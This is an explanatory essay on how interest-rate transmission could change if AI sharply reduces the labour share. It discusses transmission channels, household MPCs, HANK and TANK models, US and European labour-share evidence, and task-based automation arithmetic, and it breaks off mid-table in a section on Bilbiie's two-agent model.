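# Monetary policy transmission if AI sharply reduces the labour share

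## How do interest rates reach spending, and where does the labour share come in?

Monetary policy transmission is how a change in a central bank's interest rate affects spending, employment and prices. To keep inflation near a target, central banks raise rates when spending exceeds what the economy can produce and cut them when it falls short. Much of the effect reaches households through work. When a rate cut increases firms' sales, they hire more people, who then spend their pay.

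The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of businesses, buildings, machines and software. Artificial intelligence could push the labour share down if firms use it to do work they now pay people for, though how far is very uncertain. After a large fall, wages would make up much less of national income, so a rate cut that works by creating jobs might raise spending less than it does today, or might have to work in another way.

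### From the policy rate to the rates people pay

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Transmission of Monetary Policy* divides the effects of a cut in the policy rate into two stages. Interest rates across the economy move first, and then activity and inflation respond. Burr and Willems (2024), in *About a rate of (general) interest*, trace both stages for Britain, where the policy rate is the interest rate commercial banks earn on money they leave overnight at the Bank of England. No bank will lend to another for less than it can earn there, so the policy rate sets a floor for overnight lending rates.

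Mortgages and business loans run for years rather than overnight, so their interest rates depend on where lenders expect the policy rate to go in that time, plus a margin for the risk that the borrower defaults. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the Bank of England raised its rate by just under one percentage point, while longer-term government borrowing costs rose by nearly 1.7 points, partly because markets expected more rises. Similarly, a cut can lower mortgage rates much more if it looks like the first of several than if it looks like a one-off. Savers earn less when banks lower deposit rates in response.

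Most decisions depend on the real interest rate, which is the nominal (stated) rate minus expected inflation. Money in a savings account that pays 2 per cent while prices rise by 5 per cent loses about 3 per cent of its purchasing power in a year, which is a reason to spend it now. A one-point cut in the nominal rate lowers the real rate by one point only if expected inflation does not change. If expected inflation also fell by one point, the real rate would stay the same.

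An interest rate cut can affect jobs and production because prices and wages adjust slowly, which is called nominal rigidity. If they all adjusted at once, people would want to buy more after the cut, but the economy could not produce more, so prices would jump until purchasing power was back where it started. Burr and Willems cite estimates that only about 20 per cent of British prices changed in a given month before the pandemic, and that employers typically reset wages once a year. A firm that gains customers before it changes its prices sells more and needs more staff. The effect wears off as prices catch up, so monetary policy can shift employment for a few years but not permanently.

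### The channels

A lower real interest rate makes saving less rewarding and borrowing cheaper, so some households bring purchases forward. Economists call this intertemporal substitution. It only works for people who have savings to run down or can borrow, and the effect seems to be fairly weak in Britain.

The employment channel runs through jobs, hours and wages. Once sales rise, firms take on staff or offer overtime, earnings go up, and part of the earnings comes back to firms as further sales. Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, use this to separate two kinds of effect. Direct effects come from the interest rate itself and would occur even if nobody's labour income changed; indirect effects come from the changes in income that follow. A family with no savings and no spare credit barely notices the direct effects, but it responds strongly to a new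 job. Here the labour share enters most plainly, because it governs how much of the income from extra production arrives as pay. (Strictly, what counts is labour's share of the additional income, which need not equal its share of the total.)

The debt-service channel, or cash-flow channel, works through interest payments. A rate cut leaves borrowers with more money and savers with less. In Britain, where household debts and deposits are about equal, these gains and losses roughly cancel, but spending still rises because borrowers adjust their spending by more than savers do. If a household spends whatever remains after its mortgage payment, its spending depends on the nominal rate, whatever happens to expected inflation. Fixed-rate mortgages delay the effect until the borrower refinances, although some people change their spending in anticipation.

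Lower interest rates raise spending through the asset-price channel. Shares, bonds and houses are claims on future income, and a lower rate makes a given stream of future income worth more today. Owners who feel richer spend some of the gain, and homeowners can borrow against a more valuable house. How much spending rises depends on who owns the assets and how easily they can access the money. For example, about three-quarters of British household financial wealth consists of pension entitlements.

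Firms compare the return they expect from a machine or a building with the cost of financing it. A lower interest rate reduces that cost and makes more projects worthwhile, which is the cost-of-capital channel. Some of the extra investment is only brought forward, since a firm that planned to replace its equipment next year may do it now and then buy less later.

The exchange-rate channel matters most in small open economies. Lower British rates make sterling deposits less attractive to foreign investors, so the pound tends to fall. Exports become cheaper abroad and imports more expensive at home, which shifts demand towards British producers. Little of this happens if other central banks cut rates at the same time. The credit channel amplifies several of the others, because borrowers look safer when incomes and house prices rise, and banks then lend more freely.

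This extra spending then raises prices. The Phillips curve describes the relation between inflation and the strength of the labour market or of output. When fewer people are out of work, employers have to compete for staff, so wages rise and firms pass the higher costs on. Two other channels bypass the labour market. More expensive imports feed directly into consumer prices, and firms that expect higher costs may raise their prices early.

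The British studies that Burr and Willems collect estimate that an unexpected one-percentage-point rise in the policy rate, acting through all channels, lowered output by 0.5 to 1.4 per cent and the price level by 0.3 to 1.0 per cent, with the peak usually one to three years later. One study puts the rise in unemployment at half a percentage point. The methods assume that a cut has equal and opposite effects, so applying these estimates to cuts requires some caution. How much each channel contributes is much less settled and depends heavily on how a model treats households.

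### Whose income rises, and how much of it they spend

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of extra income that a household spends within a given period. Economists also use the term for extra wealth, for which the MPC is usually much lower. Kaplan and colleagues take an average MPC of about 25 per cent within a quarter from studies of American government payments. *A UK-HANK model* (Albuquerque, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bank of England model in which households spend about 20 pence of an extra pound within a year. This figure is lower than the American one even though it covers a longer period. Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge that it is towards the low end of British survey evidence, but point to recent work that doubts the higher estimates. Economists more widely agree that MPCs vary greatly between households, and that those with little ready money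 tend to spend the largest share of any extra income.

This is why it can matter whether income arrives as wages or profits. In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists, who represent the richest tenth of Americans, spend about 1 per cent of any addition to their wealth in a year. An extra 100 in wages therefore raises spending by 100, while an extra 100 in profits, which capitalists add to their wealth, raises it by about 1.

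These assumptions are deliberately stark. Real workers save, and some shareholders are pensioners living on their investments. If instead, as an illustration, workers spend 50 of the extra 100 and shareholders spend 10, moving 100 from workers to shareholders lowers spending by 40, before anyone else reacts.

The MPC evidence is not enough to establish even the milder version, because it comes largely from small, one-off payments, whereas the rise in profits would be large and lasting. In the simplest theory of saving, a household that expects extra income to continue spends nearly all of it, whether the household is rich or poor. Fornaro and Wolf get a different answer by assuming that rich people value wealth for its own sake, and so save a growing share of their income as they get richer. Much of their result depends on this assumption.

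Economists study these differences with three families of New Keynesian model, meaning models in which prices or wages move slowly:

- A RANK model (representative agent) has one household that stands for everybody, so it cannot matter who receives the income.
- A TANK model (two agents) has a group that can save and borrow freely and a group that lives hand to mouth, with an MPC of one.
- A HANK model (heterogeneous agents) has a full distribution of households, which face income risks they cannot insure against and limits on what they can borrow. MPCs then differ from household to household and change over time.

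Debortoli and Galí (2025), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, find that a suitably extended TANK model comes close to the more complex HANK model in its results for the whole economy. The standard TANK model does not. Among other things, it omits the difference in how much hand-to-mouth households and other households depend on labour and capital income. A model used to study a fall in the labour share needs to include that difference.

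### A change in transmission or a shock to demand

A fall in the labour share need not lower workers' pay. Suppose the share falls very sharply, from 60 to 40 per cent. If national income stays at 100, pay drops from 60 to 40 and capital income rises from 40 to 60. But if AI also makes the economy 50 per cent larger, workers receive 40 per cent of 150, which is still 60, while capital income rises from 40 to 90. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a declining share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. In their model of a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labour share, and as long as the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share.

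If total income is unchanged but 20 units of it move from workers to owners, spending falls by 8, using the invented MPCs of 50 per cent for workers and 10 per cent for owners. This is a shock to demand that the central bank did not cause, and it has not yet changed how strongly the bank's interest rate affects spending.

Fornaro and Wolf consider such a shock with the real interest rate held fixed. In their example, the capital share rises from 40 to 43 per cent, and automation would raise output by 10 per cent if everyone stayed employed. Workers spend all they earn, so capital income must equal capitalists' consumption plus firms' investment, and at a fixed real rate only one level of capital income meets that condition. With a larger capital share, output must therefore fall to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of about 7 per cent, to keep capital income the same. If the central bank lowers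 the real rate far enough over time to keep everyone employed, output rises by the 10 per cent instead. Fornaro and Wolf present the slump as a possibility, not a forecast.

Transmission is how much spending changes when the interest rate changes. Write demand as D(r, s), where r is the real interest rate and s is the labour share. The demand shock from a falling labour share is the change in D when s falls and r stays the same. The effect on transmission is the difference between how much a one-point cut in r changes D when s is 60 per cent and how much it does when s is 40 per cent. The shock depends on ∂D/∂s and the change in transmission depends on ∂²D/∂r∂s, so you cannot infer one from the other.

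Suppose demand is 100 and a one-point cut in interest rates would raise it to 101. The labour share then falls, and demand drops to 92 at the same interest rate. If a one-point cut now raises demand to 93, monetary policy works about as well as before, but the central bank has a larger shortfall to offset. If the cut raises demand only to 92.5, each cut has lost about half its force. The cut could also raise demand to 94, which would make each cut about twice as powerful as before.

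People confuse weak demand with weak transmission partly because both are affected by the same fact, that workers spend more of an extra pound than shareholders do. Weak demand calls for lower rates, as long as there is room to cut them, whereas weak transmission means that a cut of a given size has less effect, in a boom as much as in a slump. A slump after a wave of automation would not by itself show that rate cuts had stopped working.

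Central bank economists have begun to make similar distinctions. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, separates AI's effect on how short-run shocks reach inflation from its slower effect on the benchmarks policymakers use, such as the natural rate of interest (the real rate consistent with full employment and stable inflation). Hartmann and Maver (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Monetary Policy*, distinguish changes in the economy that call for a different interest rate from changes in what a given interest rate does. They leave open the direction of the second kind of change. Monetary policy would affect consumption more if AI mainly adds to the number of poorer households, who respond more to it, but could affect consumption less if AI mainly raises the incomes of richer and more skilled people, who respond little.

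## Has the labour share fallen, and is AI lowering it?

The US labour share has fallen considerably since 2000, and much of the fall came before AI could have had much effect. _The R*–Labor Share Nexus_ (Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that workers in the nonfarm business sector received between 60 and 65 per cent of its output from 1970 to 2000, and about 55 per cent in recent years. The sector produces about three-quarters of US output and excludes farms, government, non-profits and the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves. The paper also finds that the labour share moves together with the natural rate of interest, which affects how far central banks can cut rates.

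The US labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9 per cent in early 2000, about 11 percentage points higher. Another official measure, which covers the whole economy, divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports the fall in that measure, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it is below half.

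The 2026 low reflects higher inflation and slower pay growth rather than a sudden effect of AI. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* calculates the change in the labour share as growth in hourly pay, minus inflation, minus growth in productivity (output per hour). In the business sector, hourly pay rose by 3.5 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the price of output by 4.7 per cent and productivity by 2.1 per cent. In the year before that, productivity grew at the same rate, but pay rose by 4.3 per cent and prices by only 2.0 per cent, so the labour share barely moved. Bernstein links the higher inflation to war.

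Those September figures imply that the share fell by about 3 per cent over the year. Later data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) show a fall of only 1.8 per cent over the same period, and of 1.6 per cent (a little under one percentage point) in the year to the third quarter. Revisions may therefore have raised the record low somewhat, but they would not change the longer-term trend since 2000.

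Autor and Kausik find that in eleven industrialised countries other than the United States, including Japan, Germany, France and Britain, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, by an average of 0.06 per cent a year, or about one percentage point over the whole period. But Loukas Karabarbounis, in an abstract reproduced in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026), documents a continuing decline in the United States, in other countries and across various industries. The starting year probably explains some of the disagreement, because much of the research on a global decline starts in the 1980s. Firms in all these countries could buy the same computers and software, so technology alone is unlikely to explain why the American share fell so much further.

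### What counts as pay

All these percentages depend on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A plumber who runs his own business earns a single sum, partly for his labour and partly as a return on his van and tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that business owners earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If employees average $40 an hour and the plumber works 2,000 hours, the Bureau counts $80,000 as his pay, even if he made only $60,000. The measure based on gross domestic income counts none of his earnings as employee pay, which is one reason it is lower.

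Economists can avoid the problem by looking only at corporations, but changes in US tax law have distorted the corporate figures. Over the past few decades, these changes encouraged many businesses to become partnerships or "S corporations", which pass their profits directly to the owners' personal tax returns. A doctor who owns her practice can then take as profit what she used to take as salary. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose work Bernstein describes, conclude that this relabelling explains about a third of the fall in the labour share. Much of the relabelled pay is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owners often do the work themselves. The doctor's income has not changed, and presumably neither have her spending habits, so this part of the decline should make little difference to monetary policy.

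The labour share also depends on whether income is measured before or after depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and software lose as they age. Gross measures count depreciation as part of capital's income, although owners have to spend that money on replacements to maintain their capital. Suppose output is 100, wages are 60 and depreciation is 10. The gross labour share is 60 per cent, and the net share, which subtracts depreciation from output, is 60/90, or 67 per cent. If wages then fall to 57 and depreciation rises to 15, with output unchanged, the gross share drops to 57 per cent while the net share stays at 67 per cent. Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly, so an economy that invests heavily in AI could show a falling gross share without the owners of capital having much more to spend. The net share is usually the better guide for questions about consumer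 demand.

None of these adjustments removes the US decline. Bernstein accepts the relabelling estimate but thinks the rest of the fall reflects a genuine loss of ground by workers. Cho and Williams note that alternative measures show a similar pattern.

### How automation changes the split

Many economists model production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version of this task model. In its simplest form, firms spend the same amount on every task, and if a task becomes cheaper, they buy proportionately more of it. The capital share therefore equals the share of tasks that machines do. When machines do 40 per cent of the tasks, their owners receive 40 per cent of spending and workers receive 60 per cent. If AI took over another 20 tasks in every 100, a third of those people still do, the labour share would fall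 from 60 to 40 per cent.

What happens to wages also depends on how much money the machines save. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates a displacement effect, which hurts workers because machines take over their tasks, from a productivity effect, which helps them because lower costs allow the economy to produce more and raise the demand for labour. In the equal-weights model it is possible to compare the two directly. Let α be the share of tasks that capital does, and let c be the cost of doing a task with labour divided by the cost of doing it with capital. If the amounts of labour and capital are given, automating a small extra fraction Δα of all tasks has two effects:

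- Output rises by about Δα × ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- The labour share falls by a proportion of Δα / (1 − α).

Wages rise only if ln c exceeds 1 / (1 − α). With a labour share of 60 per cent, c must be above 5.3, so a machine has to do the work for less than a fifth of what a worker costs.

Suppose AI takes over one more task in every hundred, and the labour share falls from 60 to 59 per cent, a drop of 1.7 per cent. If AI does the task for half of what a worker costs, output rises by only 0.7 per cent and wages fall by about 1 per cent. If it does the task for a tenth of the cost, output rises by 2.3 per cent and wages rise by about 0.6 per cent. The labour share falls equally in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so" automation because it replaces people without making the economy much more productive. Wages would rise more or fall less if firms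 also built more machines, because each worker would have more capital to work with.

The equal-weights model leaves out another possibility, which is that AI makes capital cheaper or more plentiful without changing who does which task. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when capital becomes relatively cheaper. Autor and Kausik's production function implies that

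capital income / labour income = [α / (1 − α)] × k^((σ − 1)/σ),

where k is the amount of capital per hour worked. If σ is exactly 1, k drops out and the capital share is α again. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) explains the logic: a fall in the relative cost of capital leads firms to use proportionately more of it, so the two changes offset each other and total payments to capital stay in line with payments to labour.

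If σ is above 1, firms increase their use of capital by more than its relative cost falls, so the labour share declines. If σ is below 1, machines need people to work with them, so extra machines make workers scarcer and raise the labour share. In an economy with a labour share of 60 per cent, and units chosen so that k starts at 1, doubling k lowers the labour share to 54 per cent if σ is 1.5 and raises it to 75 per cent if σ is 0.5. An increase in α lowers the labour share whatever the value of σ.

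AI can lower the labour share by taking over tasks, or by making capital more plentiful if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Published estimates mostly lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so σ could be above or below 1. Autor and Kausik estimate it at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the eleven other countries together, with a wide margin of error on the second. On these estimates, more data centres and software would not by themselves reduce the labour share, and AI would have to take over work that people do now.

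Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the US labour share raises wages by about 2.4 per cent after both effects. They attribute about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. These magnitudes deserve little weight because the formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which makes the result depend on the units. Counting capital in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars would turn the estimated US gain into a loss. The cost comparison above does not have this problem, because c is a ratio of two costs. It supports the more modest claim that wages can rise while the labour share falls, provided the savings are large.

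Yango models AI as a separate kind of capital with its own elasticity of substitution for labour. In this model, AI raises wages unless that elasticity exceeds a threshold, which Yango places well above standard estimates. But those estimates describe robots, computers and other past machines, and AI may be a closer substitute for people. Cleveland Fed economists Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) describe opinion on this as divided, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who expect AI to replace white-collar labour easily.

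### Why the share fell before AI

Cheaper capital goods are one of the leading explanations for the fall in the labour share. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) reports that Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the global decline since the 1980s to the falling price of investment goods, especially computers and information technology. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, as Autor and Kausik estimate, cheaper capital should have raised the labour share, and something else must have caused the decline.

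Automation does not face the same objection, because it raises α. Robots on a car assembly line reduce the car industry's labour share even if people and robots are poor substitutes in the economy as a whole. But α is difficult to measure directly. Economists often infer automation from what it might affect, such as wages or employment in certain occupations, which also have other causes.

Market power can lower the labour share without any automation, because a firm with few competitors can charge well above its costs and keep the difference as profit. The total share can also fall without a change inside any firm, if customers move to large companies with high profits and relatively few employees. Autor and Kausik's case for higher wages assumes competition. If market power is behind the fall, they would expect wages to suffer directly, because no productivity gain would make up for it.

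Globalisation can lower the share in rich countries when firms move their most labour-intensive stages of production abroad and keep the more capital-intensive ones at home. Weaker unions may leave workers with less bargaining power, and economists have also linked the decline to an ageing workforce. These explanations overlap. A firm might use the threat of moving abroad or buying robots to hold down wages, and the statistics would not show which cause was responsible. Economists do not seem to agree on how much of the US decline each cause explains.

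### What the evidence on AI shows so far

The labour share can fall for many reasons besides AI, so a fall cannot be the "surefire marker" of AI agent adoption that Haver Analytics calls it. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare places, firms or jobs with more AI to otherwise similar ones with less.

Minniti and colleagues examine whether the labour share later fell more in European regions where inventors filed more AI patents, including those for machine learning and language processing. They control for other technology, investment, productivity, population change, the mix of industries and market concentration. A doubling of AI patenting is associated with a labour share that is 0.5 to 1.6 per cent lower, or about 2.1 per cent lower after the 2008 recession. The average labour share in their data is 52 per cent, so the main estimates amount to 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points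 per doubling. They calculate that AI may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points in total.

A later column on the same research, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, 2026), gives the effect of a doubling as 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, about twice the effect reported in the paper. This looks like a slip, since the paper consistently uses per cent. The column adds that the data cover 238 regions in 21 countries from 2000 to 2017, and that the decline was strongest in areas with a large industrial base.

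This is the most direct evidence available on AI and the labour share, and the effect is small. It is a limited guide to the future because patents show where people invent AI, which may be far from where firms use it, and the data stop five years before ChatGPT. Workers with medium and high levels of education lost the most, through lower wages, with no clear change in their share of employment. Less educated workers' wages also weakened, but mild job growth partly offset the loss.

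*Revenue per Worker Is Up* (2026), an October post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, uses annual reports to study the rise in US productivity growth from about 1 per cent a year in the 2010s to about 2 per cent since 2019. Revenue per worker at listed firms also grew faster, and the gains went into profit margins. This fits the fall in the labour share and suggests that workers do not automatically benefit from higher productivity. It is weak evidence on AI's role, because the acceleration dates from 2019, before firms had generative AI to use, and profit margins can widen for many reasons.

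The evidence on jobs is stronger. In *AI and the US labour market*, a study for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) divide American occupations into three groups by the risk that AI will replace their workers. Their index is based on both how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do and how far AI supports the worker. For example, a computer programmer and a computer science teacher have the same exposure to AI, but the teacher has a lower risk of replacement because more of the work needs a person.

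Employment in high-risk occupations, which include economists and graphic designers, fell by more than 4 per cent between 2019 and 2025. In low-risk occupations, such as electricians and high school teachers, it grew by 13 per cent. Moder and Pommer compare occupations within the same industry, so that a decline in manufacturing, for example, does not count as an effect of AI. Employment growth was still about 15 percentage points lower in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones. The gap has widened faster since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They find no significant difference in wage growth and call the effect on total employment inconclusive.

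The comparison shows that employment has shifted between occupations, but it is less clear that AI caused the shift. Moder and Pommer do not measure whether firms adopted AI. The pandemic also changed office work after 2019, and they cite a study that finds an occupation's exposure to generative AI is strongly correlated with working from home. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Iscenko and Millet, who find that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They argue that the timing fits the rise in interest rates better than it fits AI. If so, some of what looks like AI replacing workers may be monetary policy acting through the employment channel.

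In Europe, AI patenting was associated with lower wages for educated workers and little change in their employment, while in the United States, occupations exposed to AI lost jobs without a clear change in wages. Both results could be right, because the studies cover different periods and measure AI differently. If the labour share fell because of lower pay, more people would remain in work than if it fell because of lost jobs, even if total wages fell by the same amount.

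The overall US labour market had not weakened much by early 2026. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in February that the market was stabilising after slowing through the previous summer. According to ArcaMax, his colleague Lisa Cook said that unemployment among recent graduates had risen as some employers gave entry-level tasks to AI, but that the overall rate was only 4.3 per cent and layoffs remained low.

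Forecasts of larger effects rest on judgement about what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Cook said AI might displace workers before it creates new jobs, so that unemployment rises and some people leave the labour force during the transition. She also thought AI could take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics. The observed effect of AI on the labour share is, at most, a fraction of a percentage point in one set of European data, and a fall of 10 or 20 points is a projection.

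### The reference case

From here on, the reference case is the earlier example, in which the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. In one version, output is the same as it would have been without AI, and in the other it is 50 per cent higher.

| | Before | After, output unchanged | After, output 50 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Labour share | 60% | 40% | 40% |
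| Total wages | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 60 | 90 |

If output does not change, total wages fall by a third. Output has to rise by 50 per cent for total wages to stay the same, and by more than that for them to increase.

The example's starting point of 60 per cent is a round number near the bottom of the US range before 2000 and above the latest US figures. The 20-point fall is very large by historical standards, so the example should not be read as a forecast. At the average pace since 2000, the US labour share would take about 47 years to fall that far, and the highest estimate of AI's effect in Europe is about a sixty-fifth of that amount.

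Firms automate to save money, and those savings normally raise output at least a little, so the version with unchanged output is an extreme case of so-so automation. Output could also stay unchanged if many of the people AI displaced did not find other work, or if the labour share fell because of market power. In the equal-weights model, with the amounts of labour and capital held constant, the version with higher output requires machines that initially do the newly automated tasks for about an eleventh of what workers cost. With more investment, a smaller cost advantage would be enough for the same gain.

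Total wages of 60 can also affect households very differently. If employment does not change, the average worker earns as much as before. If a fifth of workers lose their jobs, the rest earn 25 per cent more on average, while those who lost their jobs depend on savings, family or the state.

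## Which channels carry monetary policy when households differ?

How much a lower labour share could change the effects of monetary policy depends partly on how much of those effects runs through wages today. In a leading HANK model of the United States, higher wages account for about half of the rise in consumption after a rate cut. In the Bank of England's model, wages, financial income and government budgets together account for only about a sixth of the effect on British GDP. Both results depend on who receives firms' profits in the model, so they are an uncertain guide to what happens when profits grow at the expense of wages.

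### How a HANK model works

In the model that Kaplan and colleagues fit to US data, each household's earning power jumps up or down at random. Some jumps happen roughly every three years and mostly fade within months, while others happen roughly once in a working life and take decades to fade. Households can't buy insurance against a fall in earning power, so they save to protect themselves. They can also borrow, but only up to three months of average earnings (about $16,500) and at a real interest rate of 8 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent they earn on liquid savings.

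Households can hold liquid assets, such as bank deposits, which they can spend at any time, and illiquid assets, which in the model are capital and company shares. Illiquid assets return 5.7 per cent a year, but households pay a fee to move money in or out. A household may therefore keep most of its wealth in illiquid assets and almost none in the bank. About 30 per cent of households in the model have no liquid wealth, and roughly two-thirds of these own illiquid assets. Economists call this latter group the wealthy hand-to-mouth, and they may spend extra income rather than save it, even though they own capital.

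Earlier HANK models had only one asset and could not combine a realistic amount of wealth with a realistic MPC. When households in these models held as much wealth as Americans do and could spend all of it freely, they hardly reacted to a small payment. In the two-asset model, total wealth is about three times annual output, and the average household still spends 16 per cent of an unexpected $500 within three months.

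### Splitting the effect of a rate cut

Kaplan and colleagues simulate an unexpected interest rate cut of one percentage point that fades over about six quarters. They calculate how wages, government transfers and asset returns change as a result. They then expose the model's households to one change at a time, hold everything else fixed, and measure how much consumption rises. The direct effect is the response to the interest rate alone.

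Over the first year, the direct effect makes up 19 per cent of the rise in consumption. Higher wages contribute 51 per cent and government transfers 32 per cent, while changes in share prices and the return on illiquid assets subtract 2 per cent. Transfers rise because the government pays less interest on its debt, collects more tax and, in the main version of the model, gives the gain directly to households. The direct effect makes up between 94 and 99 per cent of the total in the RANK models that Kaplan and colleagues use for comparison, and between 50 and 69 per cent in their TANK models.

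The direct effect is small in HANK because few households respond much to a lower interest rate on its own. Those with no liquid savings have nothing to run down, and borrowing is expensive. Those with a few thousand dollars in the bank keep most of it in case their income falls. People with large liquid savings lose interest income, which offsets part of the incentive to spend sooner, and some savers move money into illiquid assets instead of spending it. Households without liquid wealth account for a fifth of consumption but more than two-fifths of its initial response, and they respond to wages and transfers, not to the interest rate.

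Monetary policy need not lose half its strength if wages stopped responding, because owners would then receive the extra income and spend some of it. In RANK, hardly any of the effect runs through income, yet a rate cut raises consumption about 70 per cent as much as in HANK.

The size of the effect also varies much more between versions of the model than the contribution of wages does:

| Version of the HANK model | Consumption response (RANK = 100) | Direct effect | Wages | Transfers | Illiquid assets and share prices |
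|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 142 | 19% | 51% | 32% | −2% |
| Government mostly reduces its debt instead of raising transfers | 81 | 42% | 49% | 9% | 0% |
| All profits go into illiquid assets | 100 | 22% | 56% | 38% | −16% |
| Only a tenth of profits go into illiquid assets | 314 | 15% | 51% | 19% | 15% |

Wages contribute about half of the total response in all four versions, although the size of that response varies almost fourfold. In a further version, where the government spends what it saves on interest on goods and services, wages contribute 81 per cent. The government's use of these savings is enough to determine whether monetary policy is stronger or weaker than in RANK.

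The assumption about profits matters because in this model a rate cut makes profits fall. Wages rise faster than firms can raise their prices, so the margin on each sale shrinks. If the whole loss comes out of households' illiquid accounts, less money is available for investment, which lowers demand for workers. In the main version, a third of profits go into illiquid accounts, and the rest are paid to households as bonuses in proportion to their earning power. Kaplan and colleagues chose this split to stop falling profits from reducing investment in a boom, and it also roughly fits the US data. They regard the version with the very large response as unrealistic because investment reacts far too much.

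The model's labour share is 60 per cent, the same as at the start of the reference case. Including the bonuses, about two-thirds of income goes to households in proportion to what they can earn.

### The Bank of England's model

UK-HANK, which Albuquerque and colleagues built to match the British economy between 1993 and 2023, has a labour share of 68 per cent. Its illiquid asset is housing. A third of households rent, and just over half of the owners have a mortgage. Buyers can borrow up to 95 per cent of a home's value or 4.5 times their income, whichever is less. About half of all households have more debt than financial assets, as in the survey data. But the richest tenth hold only 36 per cent of wealth in the model, compared with 48 per cent in reality.

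Households in UK-HANK cut their spending by 26 pence within a year if they lose a pound but raise it by 20 pence if they gain one, because a loss pushes them closer to their borrowing limits. These marginal propensities to consume (MPCs) are low partly because homeowners can borrow against their houses when money is short. Only 13 per cent of these households update their view of the economy in any quarter, so the effects of a rate change build up gradually.

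In the model, a one-point rise in the policy rate lowers GDP by 0.7 per cent at its peak, about six quarters later. Albuquerque and colleagues compare this with seven studies of British data, in which the average fall is 0.9 per cent. The model's effect on the price level is 1.6 per cent, much further from the studies' average of 0.9 per cent.

About half of the peak fall in GDP comes from direct effects. The largest of these is intertemporal substitution, followed by the higher cost of capital, which reduces investment. Interest payments add only a little. The exchange rate, housing and a mixed group of other channels each contribute about a sixth of the total fall. The mixed group includes lower wages and shorter hours, lower financial income and changes in the government's budget. All of these reduce GDP, so wages and hours account for at most about a sixth of the fall.

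The American model attributes half of the consumption response to wages, but this is not directly comparable with the UK-HANK result, which is for GDP. GDP includes investment and exports, which respond to the cost of capital and the exchange rate, so the share that runs through households' pay is bound to be smaller. The American model also has no exchange rate and no separate housing channel. Its households spend almost as much of a windfall in three months as British households in UK-HANK spend in a year, so any rise in income has a larger effect on spending. I would not treat either figure as a measurement of the employment channel, because each depends on one model's assumptions. Albuquerque and colleagues note only that their breakdown agrees well with a separate calculation for the euro area.

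Government budgets matter in both countries' models. Albuquerque and colleagues test what happens if the government keeps its debt constant after a rate increase. The peak fall in GDP is 55 per cent larger than in the main version if the government cuts its spending at once, and 20 per cent larger if it raises taxes instead.

UK-HANK is also of limited use for studying AI because it distributes all profits to households in proportion to their earning power, just as it does wages. Under this assumption, raising the capital share would hardly change who receives the income, so the model would almost inevitably show little effect on transmission. Studying a large fall in the labour share requires a model in which owners and workers are different people, or at least hold very different amounts of capital. Albuquerque and colleagues list a better account of who receives each kind of income among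 their next steps.

### When inequality makes a rate cut stronger

A TANK model is simple enough to show on paper when differences between households strengthen monetary policy. Bilbiie (2017), in *The New Keynesian Cross*, works with two numbers. The share of households that live hand to mouth is λ, and χ is the sensitivity of their income to output. If χ is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in output raises their income by 1.5 per cent. Both groups start with the same average income, and there is no investment or foreign trade. The effect of a rate cut then follows in four steps:

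- If output rises by y per cent, hand-to-mouth households earn χy per cent more and spend all of it.
- The two groups' incomes must add up to the total, so savers' income rises by y(1 − λχ)/(1 − λ) per cent.
- The rate cut makes savers raise their spending by σ per cent, exactly as the single household in RANK would.
- Savers as a group have nothing to put extra savings into, so in equilibrium their spending rises by as much as their income. Setting the two equal gives y = σ(1 − λ)/(1 − λχ).

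In RANK, output rises by σ per cent. The effect of a rate change relative to RANK is therefore (1 − λ)/(1 − λχ):

| Sensitivity of hand-to-mouth income (χ) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
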